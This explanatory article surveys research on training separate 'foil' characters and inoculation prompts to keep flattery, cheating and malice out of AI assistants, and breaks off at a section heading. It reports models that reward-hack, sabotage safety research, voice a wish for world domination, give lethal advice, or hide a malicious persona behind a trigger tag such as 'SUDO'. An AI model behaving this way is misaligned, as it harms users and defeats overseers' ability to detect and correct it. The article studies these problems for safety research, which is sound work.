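# Training contrasting characters to keep unwanted behaviour out of an AI assistant

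## What a foil character is and how a model comes to have an assistant

A foil character is a separate, clearly labelled character that developers train a language model to play in order to keep unwanted behaviour out of their AI assistant. A foil might flatter people, cheat on programming tasks or give malicious advice. The hope is that the model learns to associate these habits with the foil, and also learns that the assistant, the character users meet when no prompt asks for another, behaves differently. This is still only a proposal, as no published experiment appears to have tested the complete design as a way of improving an assistant. The evidence for and against it comes from experiments on its parts.

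The proposal assumes that a chatbot's assistant is one of many characters the same model can play.

### From many characters to one

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, developers train it to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of books, articles, computer code and forum threads. Much of this text has people in it, and predicting what they will say or do takes some representation of what they want and know. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with a short story written by a model that had only been pre-trained. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm reference. To write that story, a model needs to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Researchers use the term "persona", or "character", for a consistent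 speaker or actor that a model can simulate in this way.

A model at this stage, known as a base model, can already serve as a crude assistant. The developer writes a transcript in which a helpful assistant answers questions (one early recipe opened with fourteen such conversations), adds a new question at the end, and lets the model continue. In post-training, developers then train the model on conversations between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate answers and discouraging harmful ones. Marks and his co-authors, writing for Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, argue that the model still simulates a character after this second stage, and that post-training determines which character it is and fills in the details.

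In its formal statement, the persona selection model treats training as the weighing of evidence. Pre-training leaves the model with a spread of hypotheses about what the assistant might be like: helpful, rude, manipulative and so on. Each training example consists of an input *x* and a desired answer *y*. Hypotheses on which the assistant would answer *x* with *y* gain weight, and hypotheses on which it would not lose weight. Writing *h* for a hypothesis about the assistant's character, this is Bayes' rule:

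P(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *h*) × P(*h*)

Such an update can happen quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model starts at 99% for an honest assistant and 1% for a malicious one, and that a malicious programmer would plant a security hole in half of all answers while an honest one would leave a hole in 1% by accident. A single flawed answer then raises the probability of a malicious assistant from 1% to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Actual training moves in much smaller steps, and Marks and colleagues think a strict reading of fine-tuning as Bayesian conditioning is somewhat too strong for the evidence. In practice, they recommend asking of any training example, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character.

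Asking what kind of person would write the training text helps explain results that otherwise look bizarre. A model trained to use archaic names for birds may then say that the United States has 38 states. The bird names don't refer to the number of states, but a person who used them would probably be living in the nineteenth century.

Two parts of the theory matter for foils. The first is that the model still holds a range of possible assistants after post-training, and the text of a conversation can again shift how much weight each one gets. This is how some prompts bring out a character that the developers never meant to release. The second is that Marks and colleagues leave open whether the assistant's character accounts for everything the finished system does.

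There is fairly good evidence that a model learns its characters before one of them is selected as the assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its pre-training. At each snapshot they recorded the model's internal activity while it wrote in, say, an evil manner and while it wrote in a harmless one, then subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction in the model's internal space that pushes the text towards the trait when added during writing. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Directions from very early snapshots still steered the fully post-trained model, but they matched their final form only loosely (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is identical), so pre-training kept refining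 the traits for a long time.

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested the same prediction from the opposite direction. He instructed a post-trained model to secretly want to harm the user while acting helpfully, and removed every answer that showed any sign of this. He then used the base model to calculate the probability of each remaining answer after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description. Pooled over 30 answers, the comparison separated the secretly harmful source from an ordinary one with a score of 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1, prompted to judge which source had written the answers, scored 0.48. The base model apparently linked faint habits of wording to a type of character before anyone had trained it to be an assistant. Both studies used small models,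 with around seven billion parameters.

One observation from Marks and colleagues fits less neatly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a *user* who was about to flip a coin to choose between a task Claude likes and one it strongly dislikes. The model continued the user's text with the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other side 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model stayed near fifty-fifty. The assistant's preferences had influenced text written as the user. One explanation the researchers consider is that the assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, perhaps including every character it plays. A plan that relies on keeping characters apart has to account for that possibility.

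### Emergent misalignment

Foils are meant to solve a problem that Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues discovered by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The set held 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, and nothing in the data marked the code as flawed. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code. It also wrote that AIs should rule the world, and when a researcher posed as someone fed up with a husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while GPT-4o without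 the extra training almost never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that follows from training on a narrow kind of bad example.

Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what kind of person would hand over code with a hidden vulnerability to someone who asked for working code. It might be a malicious person, a saboteur, or someone with a sarcastic streak. Training a model on such code makes all of these characters more likely, and none of them would be a good assistant in other matters either.

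In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this explanation by looking inside the model for the character in question. They first showed that fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as fine-tuning on the code. In one example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

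To find the cause, OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features, in this case about 2.1 million. Each feature tends to respond to some recognisable kind of content. The researchers picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then turned each one up to see what it did. Ten stood out as controlling misalignment. The strongest, which OpenAI calls the "misaligned persona" feature, responds in ordinary web text mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, among them a war criminal and a scheming villain from fan fiction. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the badly trained models reduced them.

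Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to represent many bad characters in pre-training. When it is fine-tuned on bad answers, they think, strengthening one of those characters is an easy way to make the answers more probable, and this also strengthens the character's other habits. Reinforcement learning experiments give this explanation some extra support. Broad misalignment still appeared when models received only a score for each answer, with no model-written bad answers to imitate, and their written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. The ten features do not all represent a single villain, though. Several relate to sarcasm or satire, and different bad datasets activated different mixtures of features.

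In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's analysis on four open models and found similar features in all of them. In the largest, Gemma 3 27B, turning up one "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that training on bad advice also weakens some of a model's features. The feature that weakened most is most active at the marker that opens every assistant reply, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the affected models. The post speculates that training a model to adopt any new character involves suppressing the default one. If so, a developer who trains a foil is also suppressing the assistant, at least while the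 foil is speaking, and has to make sure the assistant returns afterwards.

### The foil and its ingredients

In the insecure-code data, the assistant was the only character to whom the bad answers could be attributed. Foil training attributes them to another character. *Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, an online list of possible research projects, includes a version of this idea and credits it to Sam Marks. The proposal is to train a model with several characters, in the hope that capabilities will spread between them but propensities will not.

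In an invented example dataset, a user plans to put $60,000 of savings into a café and asks for an opinion. The café needs 400 customers a day to break even, and the busiest café on the same street gets 150. The dataset contains two answers. In one, the assistant says plainly that the plan is not financially viable, points to the 150 figure, and suggests trying a market stall before signing a lease. The other answer comes after a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation to set the model's role, which reads: "You are Merrick, a consultant who flatters every client." Merrick calls the plan brilliant and urges the user to sign the lease this week. The dataset also includes a few thousand other weak plans, each with a frank answer from the assistant and a glowing one from Merrick.

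Merrick's answers are the bad examples. The line that names and describes Merrick is the label. The frank answers are the contrast examples, which show the assistant behaving well on the same requests where the foil behaves badly. These ingredients can be used separately, and most of the relevant experiments contain only some of them.

| Training set | Bad answers | Label | Good answers to similar requests |
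| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code (Betley and colleagues) | 6,000 | none | none |
| Mixed good and bad answers (Wang and colleagues) | a varying share of 6,000 | none | the rest |
| "Persona switch" (Su and colleagues) | 500 | a tag before the request | 500, to the same requests |
| The café set (invented) | one per plan | system prompt naming Merrick | one per plan |

Without the label, the café set would show an assistant that is sometimes frank and sometimes fawning. Misalignment could follow, as it did in Wang and colleagues' unlabelled mixtures of good and bad answers once about a quarter of the health answers were wrong. For code, the threshold was about three quarters. Without the contrast examples, the model would see many examples of Merrick and none of the assistant, so it would have to rely on what it had already learned about how the assistant treats a bad business plan.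 Without the bad examples, only ordinary training in good behaviour would remain, which is close to the alternative proposal of filling the training data with good AI role models. Inoculation prompting, another alternative, keeps the flattering answers but changes the prompt to request them, so that an assistant who flatters is only following instructions.

The persona-switch set comes from *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a foil experiment in the literature. They fine-tuned two open models on requests that appeared both with and without a tag such as "persona: evil". The training answers showed a bad trait when the tag was present and were benign when it was absent. In tests on health questions, the trait rose sharply with the tag and stayed near its original level without it. Su and colleagues present this as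 a danger, since someone could hide a malicious character in a model that passes ordinary tests. A developer of foils would find the same result encouraging, but it shows only that the untagged model got no worse. The more ambitious hope behind foils is that the model learns something new about what the assistant is *not* like, and the result is not evidence of that. Some of the tags were also arbitrary strings, such as "SUDO", that don't name a character.

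Foils can also serve different purposes. Merrick exists to teach a contrast, and nobody needs Merrick's skills. In the version credited to Marks, the misaligned character is given training that builds capability but might corrupt whoever receives it, and the developers then evaluate only the aligned character. The effects of training must spread much more selectively in that version, because the aligned character has to gain the skill without the bad habits.

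### Speaking as the foil and reading about it

In the café set, the model *speaks as* Merrick. The flattery appears where the assistant's replies normally go, and training directly raises the probability of those words there. A developer could instead train on material *about* Merrick, such as a story in which Merrick ruins a client, or documents stating that Merrick flatters people and the assistant does not. This seems safer because the model never has to flatter anyone itself.

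A result from Vetter and colleagues seems to support this. They searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated their misaligned-persona features, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages, cleaned up and paired with suitable prompts, never produced clear emergent misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, in a model that was incoherent about a third of the time. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers seeded by the same pages. Fine-tuning on these produced misalignment rates of up to 10.83%, in a model that was incoherent only 5% of the time. They suggest that fine-tuning may bind a character the model already knows to the role of assistant, and that web pages about villains would not do this. They cannot yet separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that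 of machine-written prose.

Training on stories can still change how an assistant behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short synthetic stories about people asking each other for advice. In 100 of them, or 1.7%, the helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The paper reports that, in ordinary conversations, the assistant then gave harmful advice 16% of the time when the user turned rude, and never when the user stayed polite. No AI appeared in any of the stories. The training data presented them as replies to a user who had asked for a story, so the assistant was in a sense their narrator, but the harmful advice came from a character.

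In another experiment, the trained assistant absorbed quirks mainly from characters who resembled it, which is the more useful finding for anyone designing a foil. Helpful characters began talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters began talking about crows. The assistant took up the bees more often, but the pattern reversed when a system prompt made the model play an unhelpful character. Vetter and colleagues' villains may have had so little effect partly because they did not resemble the assistant, though the two sets of text differ in other ways too.

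Training a model only on descriptions of a foil does not reliably stop it from learning to play the foil. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though that training included no German replies from Pangolin. Enough documents about Merrick would presumably teach a model to play Merrick too. *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* lists as an open question whether a model can learn about people only in the third person, without also learning to play them.

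On this evidence, Merrick is a riskier foil than an obvious villain would be, because a courteous consultant who answers questions about business plans is already very similar to an AI assistant.

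## The case for giving unwanted behaviour to a separate character

The idea of training a bad character on purpose has a short written history. *Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, a list published in February 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, credits the idea to Sam Marks. The center is a research group concerned that future AI systems could cause suffering on a vast scale.

Marks hopes that capabilities will spread between characters but that propensities, or habits of behaviour, will not. This hope leads to three further questions on the list. The first is whether one team could train a deceptive character whose private thoughts the good character cannot access. The second is whether another team could train a model on data known to cause misalignment, yet leave its opponents unable to bring the misalignment out. The third is whether developers could afterwards delete the bad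 character. Deletion is attractive because a fault confined to one named character may be easier to remove than one scattered through the assistant. The list includes a warning that its writers have not looked hard for flaws in most of their ideas.

Older proposals label kinds of text instead of characters. *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* describes conditional training, in which developers put tags around good and bad passages throughout pre-training. When people use the model, the software starts each reply inside a "good" tag and sets the probability of a "bad" tag to zero. Roger Dearnaley's *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024) comes closer to using separate characters. It proposes training a model entirely on synthetic text in which humans sometimes behave badly and the AI never does, then locking the model into the AI's role. The humans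 in that plan are rather like foils, although their misbehaviour never appears in an assistant's reply.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a two-character system that researchers have built with the roles reversed, so that the extra character is the honest one and reports on the main model. Its behaviour comes from an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is active only when the honest character speaks. The researchers tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to hide this. The honest character detected the cheating with 96% accuracy, while the same model without the adapter detected none of it when asked to review itself.

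The second character cannot alter the main model's behaviour, because the adapter is off whenever the main model writes. Training a foil that exists only as a name in a prompt could affect the assistant, because it changes the weights the assistant uses. That effect is partly intended for a foil like Merrick, the flattering consultant, since training on his bad advice has to change something in the model to teach it anything about the assistant.

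### Bad examples that developers cannot remove

Developers can keep flattery out of an assistant by deleting every flattering reply from its training data, provided someone can read and judge that data. Filtering works less well in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the successful ones. A model can earn a high score on a programming task by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected results, which researchers call reward hacking. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* points out that training a model never to do this would require tasks that no model can hack, and such tasks are hard to design. Strict instructions might even backfire, because a developer who forbids cheating and then unknowingly rewards it gives the model practice at cheating against orders.

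A developer who cannot find the cheats cannot attribute them one by one to a foil, but Marks's version suggests labelling the whole training environment instead. A foil, such as a contestant who will do anything for points, would do all of the hackable tasks, and the label would then cover cheats that nobody had noticed. It would also cover every honest solution, so the assistant would have to learn the skills from a character it is not supposed to resemble.

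In *RL creates split personas*, Jan Betley, whose team discovered emergent misalignment, argues that something similar already happens without labels. With enough reinforcement learning, a model adopts whichever character is most likely to earn the reward in each context. This would explain why the same model can cheat egregiously on some tasks and seem very well aligned on others. Betley offers no new experiments and describes the view as "far from being proven". If it is right, developers who use a lot of reinforcement learning are already creating several characters, and a foil would at least let them choose how those characters are separated.

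It may be possible to assign unwanted behaviour to a separate character because a reward constrains what a model does more tightly than why it does it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a model might keep good values even after training that rewards harmful or greedy actions, since the same action can come from many motives. Labelling the behaviour as the separate character's is one way to supply the motive.

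### Knowing vice in detail

Contrasting characters might also help with bad behaviour that developers could filter out of the training data. A model trained on few examples of flattery may learn only a vague concept of it, and so may not learn clearly where the assistant's tact should stop.

Trained assistants seem to portray malicious characters rather crudely. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested leading models on playing villains and found that general ability as a chatbot was a poor guide to how well they did it. When asked to play two scheming, manipulative antagonists, the models often fell back on simple aggression. *Open Character Training* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the villains that emergent misalignment produces, citing a GPT-4o model, fine-tuned on bad data, that advises someone with marital problems to hire a hitman and to "think of it as self-care". The researchers also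 deliberately trained a malicious character into the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which asked which parts of the marriage felt most suffocating and whether anything really justified continuing it. This is much closer to how a manipulative adviser would talk, though a good counsellor might ask somewhat similar questions.

However, a model's poor acting is weak evidence that it doesn't understand vice. Post-training may simply discourage convincing manipulation, and the base model in Amram's experiment detected traces of hidden malice that a prompted GPT-4.1 missed. So a model probably already knows a good deal about vice, but it may know less about what its own assistant would do in a hard case. For example, if the café owner's plan could work with some luck and the lease is already signed, some encouragement is appropriate, and a pair of answers, one from Merrick and one from the assistant,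 could show how much. A suggestion to rob a bank would teach the model nothing about how much encouragement to give. This seems to be the best version of the argument, but neither of the role-play studies tests it.

Unwanted behaviour may still spread from the foil, the character trained to show it, if the foil resembles the assistant. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), moving a training character closer to the default one made its behaviour spread more widely in all nine conditions. Developers would therefore want a foil whose behaviour would do little damage if it spread. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* observes that a misaligned AI that is indifferent to people is better than a spiteful or sadistic one. By that standard, a character that cheats out of laziness would be a better foil than one that enjoys cruelty.

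### Skills that spread and habits that stay

A developer who only wants an expert flatterer, perhaps to test a monitoring system, can train a separate model. Putting the flatterer in the same model as the assistant makes sense only if something useful transfers between the two characters, which in Marks's version is skill.

Skills plausibly spread more easily than habits. A model needs the rules of Python to predict any programmer, honest or dishonest, so it is efficient to learn them once and use them for everyone, whereas honesty varies between programmers. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* uses the term "selective generalization" for the broader aim of keeping the wanted effects of training and losing the others. Its method puts the unwanted trait into an adapter during training.

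The persona selection model does not itself predict this selective spread. Marks and colleagues note that no character from pre-training knows how to use Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so they say the model learns *that the Assistant knows* the format. By the same reasoning, a model that practises a skill as the foil might learn that the foil has it, since characters in stories differ in what they know as well as in what they want. A reader of the essay asked in the comments what difference between propensities and capabilities would make one shift and not the other, and the theory does not readily explain this.

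*Do capabilities generalize across propensities*, an informal write-up of an experiment inspired by Marks's proposal, comes closest to a direct test. The experimenter trained models on two tasks at once, each in a different style. For example, a model might learn to answer questions about 2024 news in plain text and to solve a lookup puzzle in bold type. The puzzle provides two tables, and the model must discover an unstated subtraction step, so the skill is new. The experimenter then swapped the styles and measured how much performance fell.

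On these two tasks, skill carried over almost completely between bold and plain text, and between hesitant and confident answers. It carried over less well between answers with step-by-step reasoning and answers without. A model that had learned the news questions while reasoning step by step struggled to answer them directly, though in principle they need no reasoning. On chess puzzles, the hardest task, the model lost substantial skill even when only the formatting or the tone changed. After about 5,000 training steps, its chess performance in the untrained style began to fall. If this holds more generally, difficult skills are the least likely to carry over from a foil, and they are the ones a developer would most want to take from it. But the chess task differs from the others in more than difficulty, as the experimenter says, and all the training used fixed examples instead of reinforcement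 learning.

The habits were more troublesome than the skills. The models increasingly ignored the instruction to swap styles, in some cases completely. They had apparently learned to use bold for lookup puzzles, instead of learning to use it when asked, as intended. With a foil, the equivalent failure would be a model that learns to cheat at programming whichever character is speaking. Teaching the model beforehand to connect each style with a named character did not help.

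This counts against the proposal, but the experiment's design may partly explain it. Each task appeared with only one style in training, so the style could have been tied to either the prompt or the task. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing each request with both a good and a bad answer, and the bad traits did stay with the tag. However, their experiment involved no new skill, so nobody seems to have shown both parts of what Marks hoped for in one model. Bold type and a hesitant tone are also very different from malice.

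### The argument in numbers

The persona selection model's way of weighing evidence can also show what a label should do. The numbers here are again invented. Suppose the model begins with a 5% belief that the assistant is a flatterer and a 95% belief that it is honest. Given a weak business plan, a flatterer praises it with probability 0.8 and an honest assistant with probability 0.05. After one unlabelled reply full of praise, Bayes' rule gives

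P(flatterer | praise) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46%

Now suppose the reply is labelled as Merrick's and the model treats the label as fully reliable. Merrick praises weak plans with probability 0.8 whatever the assistant is like, so the reply is equally probable under both hypotheses and the belief stays at 5%. Statisticians call this "explaining away", because a known cause already accounts for the observation and no other is needed.

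A model might also half-credit the label, treating it as a coin toss whether Merrick or the assistant wrote the words. Let *c* be the probability that the label is genuine. If the assistant is a flatterer, praise has probability 0.8 either way. If the assistant is honest, its probability is

0.8*c* + 0.05(1 − *c*)

With *c* at one half this comes to 0.425, and the belief in a flatterer rises to about 9%.

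The assistant's frank replies, by contrast, lower the belief that it is a flatterer. An honest assistant is frank about the plan with probability 0.95 and a flatterer with probability 0.2, so one frank reply reduces that belief from 5% to about 1%.

| Training example | Likelihood if flatterer ÷ likelihood if honest | Belief in a flatterer, starting from 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Praise, no label | 16 | 46% |
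| Praise, label fully credited | 1 | 5% |
| Praise, label half credited | 1.9 | 9% |
| Frank reply from the assistant | 0.21 | 1% |
| Half-credited praise and a frank reply | 0.40 | 2% |

The half-credited figure is surprisingly low, given that 46% and 5% average about 25%. This is because praise is what Merrick would write, so the reply raises the probability that the label is genuine from 50% to 90%.

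The effect of thousands of examples depends on whether the model carries over what it has inferred about the labels from one example to the next. If it starts again each time with a 50% chance that the label is genuine, five of Merrick's replies are enough to raise the belief in a flatterer to 55%. If it treats the labels as either all genuine or all spurious, the belief never reaches 10%, however many replies it sees. Including frank answers gives further protection. With these numbers, pairing one of Merrick's replies with a frank answer to the same plan lowers the belief in a flatterer as long as the model gives the label more than about a 16% chance of being genuine.

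The table also shows a weakness in the case for foils. At best, Merrick's replies leave the belief that the assistant is a flatterer unchanged. All of the improvement comes from the frank replies, which a developer could use without Merrick. In this simple version of the argument, labelling bad examples makes them harmless, which is useful when they are unavoidable but is no reason to add more.

The foil itself helps only if the model learns something from the *absence* of a label. Suppose the model learns that its training data labels nine out of ten flatterers and never labels anyone honest. A flatterer then has only a one in ten chance of being unlabelled, so the probability the model assigns to an unlabelled assistant being a flatterer falls from 5% to about 0.5% before the assistant has said anything. People reason the same way when they conclude that an unmarked cup is probably sound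 in a shop that marks its damaged goods. The more ambitious hope for foils depends on whether language models draw this inference about their own assistant, which is an empirical question.

### What the argument assumes

These calculations assume that training works something like updating on evidence. Even if it does, the results depend heavily on the likelihoods, and nobody has measured the ones a model uses. In the comments on Marks and colleagues' essay, one reader objected that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who know little about security, so the theory could have "predicted" that training on such code would do no harm. The reply was that the relevant comparison is with the same model before the training, and that the flaws in the dataset look far from accidental: in about a sixth of the examples, for instance, the code removes the access restrictions on a file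 though nobody asked for that. That is a fair answer for code, but flattery is a harder case. Plenty of kind people praise a friend's hopeless business plan, so a model might take Merrick's replies as a sign of warmth.

The result also depends on which characters the model has learned. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* uses this to explain the harm from reward hacking. Pre-training text contains many good AIs and many evil ones, but hardly any that exploit a badly designed test and are otherwise good, so when the model cheats, this mainly makes the evil character more likely. A foil offers another explanation for the cheating, but it has to be more plausible to the model than the explanations it already has.

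The second assumption is that the model treats the label as an explanation of the behaviour. Words at the top of a training example can affect a model without working as an explanation. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* considers a model whose bad training examples all begin "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and which seems almost unchanged when tested under another prompt. The model may have failed to learn the behaviour, or it may have learned to produce it mainly when that sentence appears. For a foil like Merrick, who is supposed to flatter, the second outcome is intended up to a point. But the behaviour can still partly spread to other prompts, and a model that had only learned to react to a phrase would have learned nothing about what the assistant is like.

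Finally, the calculation with a fully credited label treats Merrick and the assistant as separate people, so that facts about one are no evidence about the other. *Story Imprinting* gives some reason to doubt this, since its assistants took on traits from human characters who resembled them. The separation might also weaken during training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning makes the assistant worse and also damages the model's ability to simulate different characters and keep them distinct. If labelled examples do the same damage, training on each of Merrick's replies would weaken the separation that is supposed to make those replies safe.

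## The case for presenting the behaviour as requested rather than villainous

A foil changes who commits the bad act, while the main rival proposal keeps the assistant as the speaker and changes what the act implies about it. Marks and colleagues compare learning to bully with learning to play a bully in a school play. A child in the play may practise the same insults as a real bully, but nobody who watches a convincing performance concludes that the child is cruel.

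The invented numbers from the last section show why this could work. If the user has asked for praise of a weak business plan, an honest and obliging assistant might write it 75% of the time, and a flatterer 80%. One such reply raises the belief that the assistant is a flatterer only from 5% to 5.3%, whereas unrequested praise raised it to 46%. A request does less to limit this rise when a good assistant would usually refuse it. Suppose a good assistant would write ransomware on request 10% of the time, and a malicious one 90%. A single compliant answer then raises the belief that the assistant is malicious from 5% to 32%.

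### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds to the training prompts an instruction that requests or describes the unwanted behaviour, trains on the original answers, and removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. Two teams developed the method independently and agreed to publish together under that name in October 2025.

The simplest demonstration comes from Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths questions, with every correct answer written in both Spanish and capital letters. The model picked up both habits and kept them in ordinary conversation. To teach the capitals without the Spanish, and without any English examples, they placed the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training question and changed nothing else. When they removed the sentence after training, the model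 answered in English and still often used capitals. When they used a sentence about capitals instead, the model learned Spanish and almost never capitalised.

Their explanation is that a model learns mainly from text it predicts poorly. Without the added sentence, the model predicts the Spanish answers poorly, so training adjusts the weights to make Spanish more likely everywhere. The added sentence makes Spanish predictable, so only the capitals are left to learn. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, later measured how poorly a model predicts answers full of manipulative and cruel advice. The average loss, a standard measure of this error, was 3.70 with no added prompt, 3.36 with prompts asking for evil, and 3.83 with neutral prompts.

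The separation is less complete than the example suggests. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its learning of capitalisation. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave capitalised English answers only 35% of the time when told to be a helpful assistant, and 75% of the time when also told to be concise.

### Malice and cheating

Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment with three datasets: the insecure code, small-scale reward hacks, and harmless but odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made GPT-4.1 misaligned to some degree. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example almost completely prevented this, even for the odd tastes, which involve no malice. The researchers suspect that the model treats such data as evidence of ill intent anyway, and that the prompt explains that intent.

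The inoculated models still wrote insecure code when nobody asked for it. The prompt had prevented the malice but not the habit of writing insecure code, so a developer who also wants to remove the habit has to inoculate against it directly.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) presented cheating as requested behaviour in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on programming answers that all cheated by returning a fixed value that passed the one visible test. The inoculation prompts asked for this, for example "Your code should only work on the provided test case". When tested without these instructions, the models trained with them cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same answers alone. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than it had before training, even though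 every training answer cheated. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned correct Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

This result is closer to the selective spread Sam Marks hopes for than anything researchers have shown with separate characters, though the skill taught was basic. In three other experiments, the method reduced reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, agreement with wrong maths answers, and abuse in replies to Reddit posts, mostly with little loss of the skill the data taught.

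All of these experiments used fixed examples, whereas the strongest argument for foils concerned reinforcement learning. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method in reinforcement learning in 2025. As Marks and colleagues describe the work, training Claude to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, that desire went away. The request changed what the cheating implied about the assistant, so it could have this effect without stopping the cheating. According to Anthropic's summary of the method, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) reduced reward hacking itself by inoculating during reinforcement learning.

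For a developer with hackable training tasks, presenting the behaviour as requested is a serious alternative to training a foil. One sentence requesting the behaviour before each task covers even the cheats nobody has noticed, and the assistant learns the skills directly instead of from another character.

### Evil prompts and permissive ones

The inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" describes the assistant as a villain rather than requesting a behaviour, so it is close to a foil without a name. Other inoculation prompts explain a single act without changing the assistant's character.

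| Training prompt | What it supplies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" (Tan and colleagues) | a bad character | almost no emergent misalignment |
| The model's code often has a subtle error, but it is otherwise helpful and honest (Tan and colleagues) | one fault in a good assistant | also effective |
| The model notices that users often ask for code (Tan and colleagues) | nothing relevant | no protection |
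| "Your code should only work on the provided test case" (Wichers and colleagues) | an order to cheat | less cheating, more correct answers |
| "Give a response praising the user" (Wichers and colleagues) | an order to praise | less praise, but no drop in false agreement in most cases |

The second row suggests that the character need not be a villain. When Tan and colleagues tested this on the insecure code, describing a good assistant with one fault worked about as well as describing an evil one. The third row is a placebo, worded as closely as possible to the second. They also cite the original insecure-code experiments, in which the model did not become broadly misaligned when the user wanted the flawed code for teaching. They regard this as a form of inoculation.

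How strongly a prompt produces the behaviour seems to matter more than whether it describes a villain. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and compared this with how well the instruction protected the model. The correlations were 0.57 for both cheating and agreement with wrong answers, 0.69 for abuse, and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. Still, small changes of wording had effects that were hard to predict. In Tan's tests, "You are malicious" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" was much less effective. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked considerably better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

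That maths experiment is the most relevant to Merrick, the flattering consultant. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on conversations in which a user proposed a correct solution and the model praised the user, confirmed the answer and worked through the problem. Since the user was always right, the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Instructions to gush or to praise the user reduced the amount of praise, but most left the false agreement unchanged or made it worse. Stating that the user's solution was correct worked much better. Flattery apparently has at least two parts, a warm manner and a false judgement, and the model may still learn one if the prompt accounts only for the other. Describing Merrick as someone who "flatters every client" could easily have this fault.

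There is some disagreement about why any of these prompts work. In the discussion under the papers' joint announcement, also called *Inoculation prompting*, one of the researchers on the Wichers project says the original theory was that a model asked to cheat can do so without going against anyone's wishes. The researcher now thinks the prompt works mainly by making the model behave *worse* than the training data, so that training does not need to strengthen a cheating character. If so, the school play comparison is slightly misleading, because the benefit comes from the bad answer being expected, whether because of a request or a villain.

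### Supplying the trait inside the model

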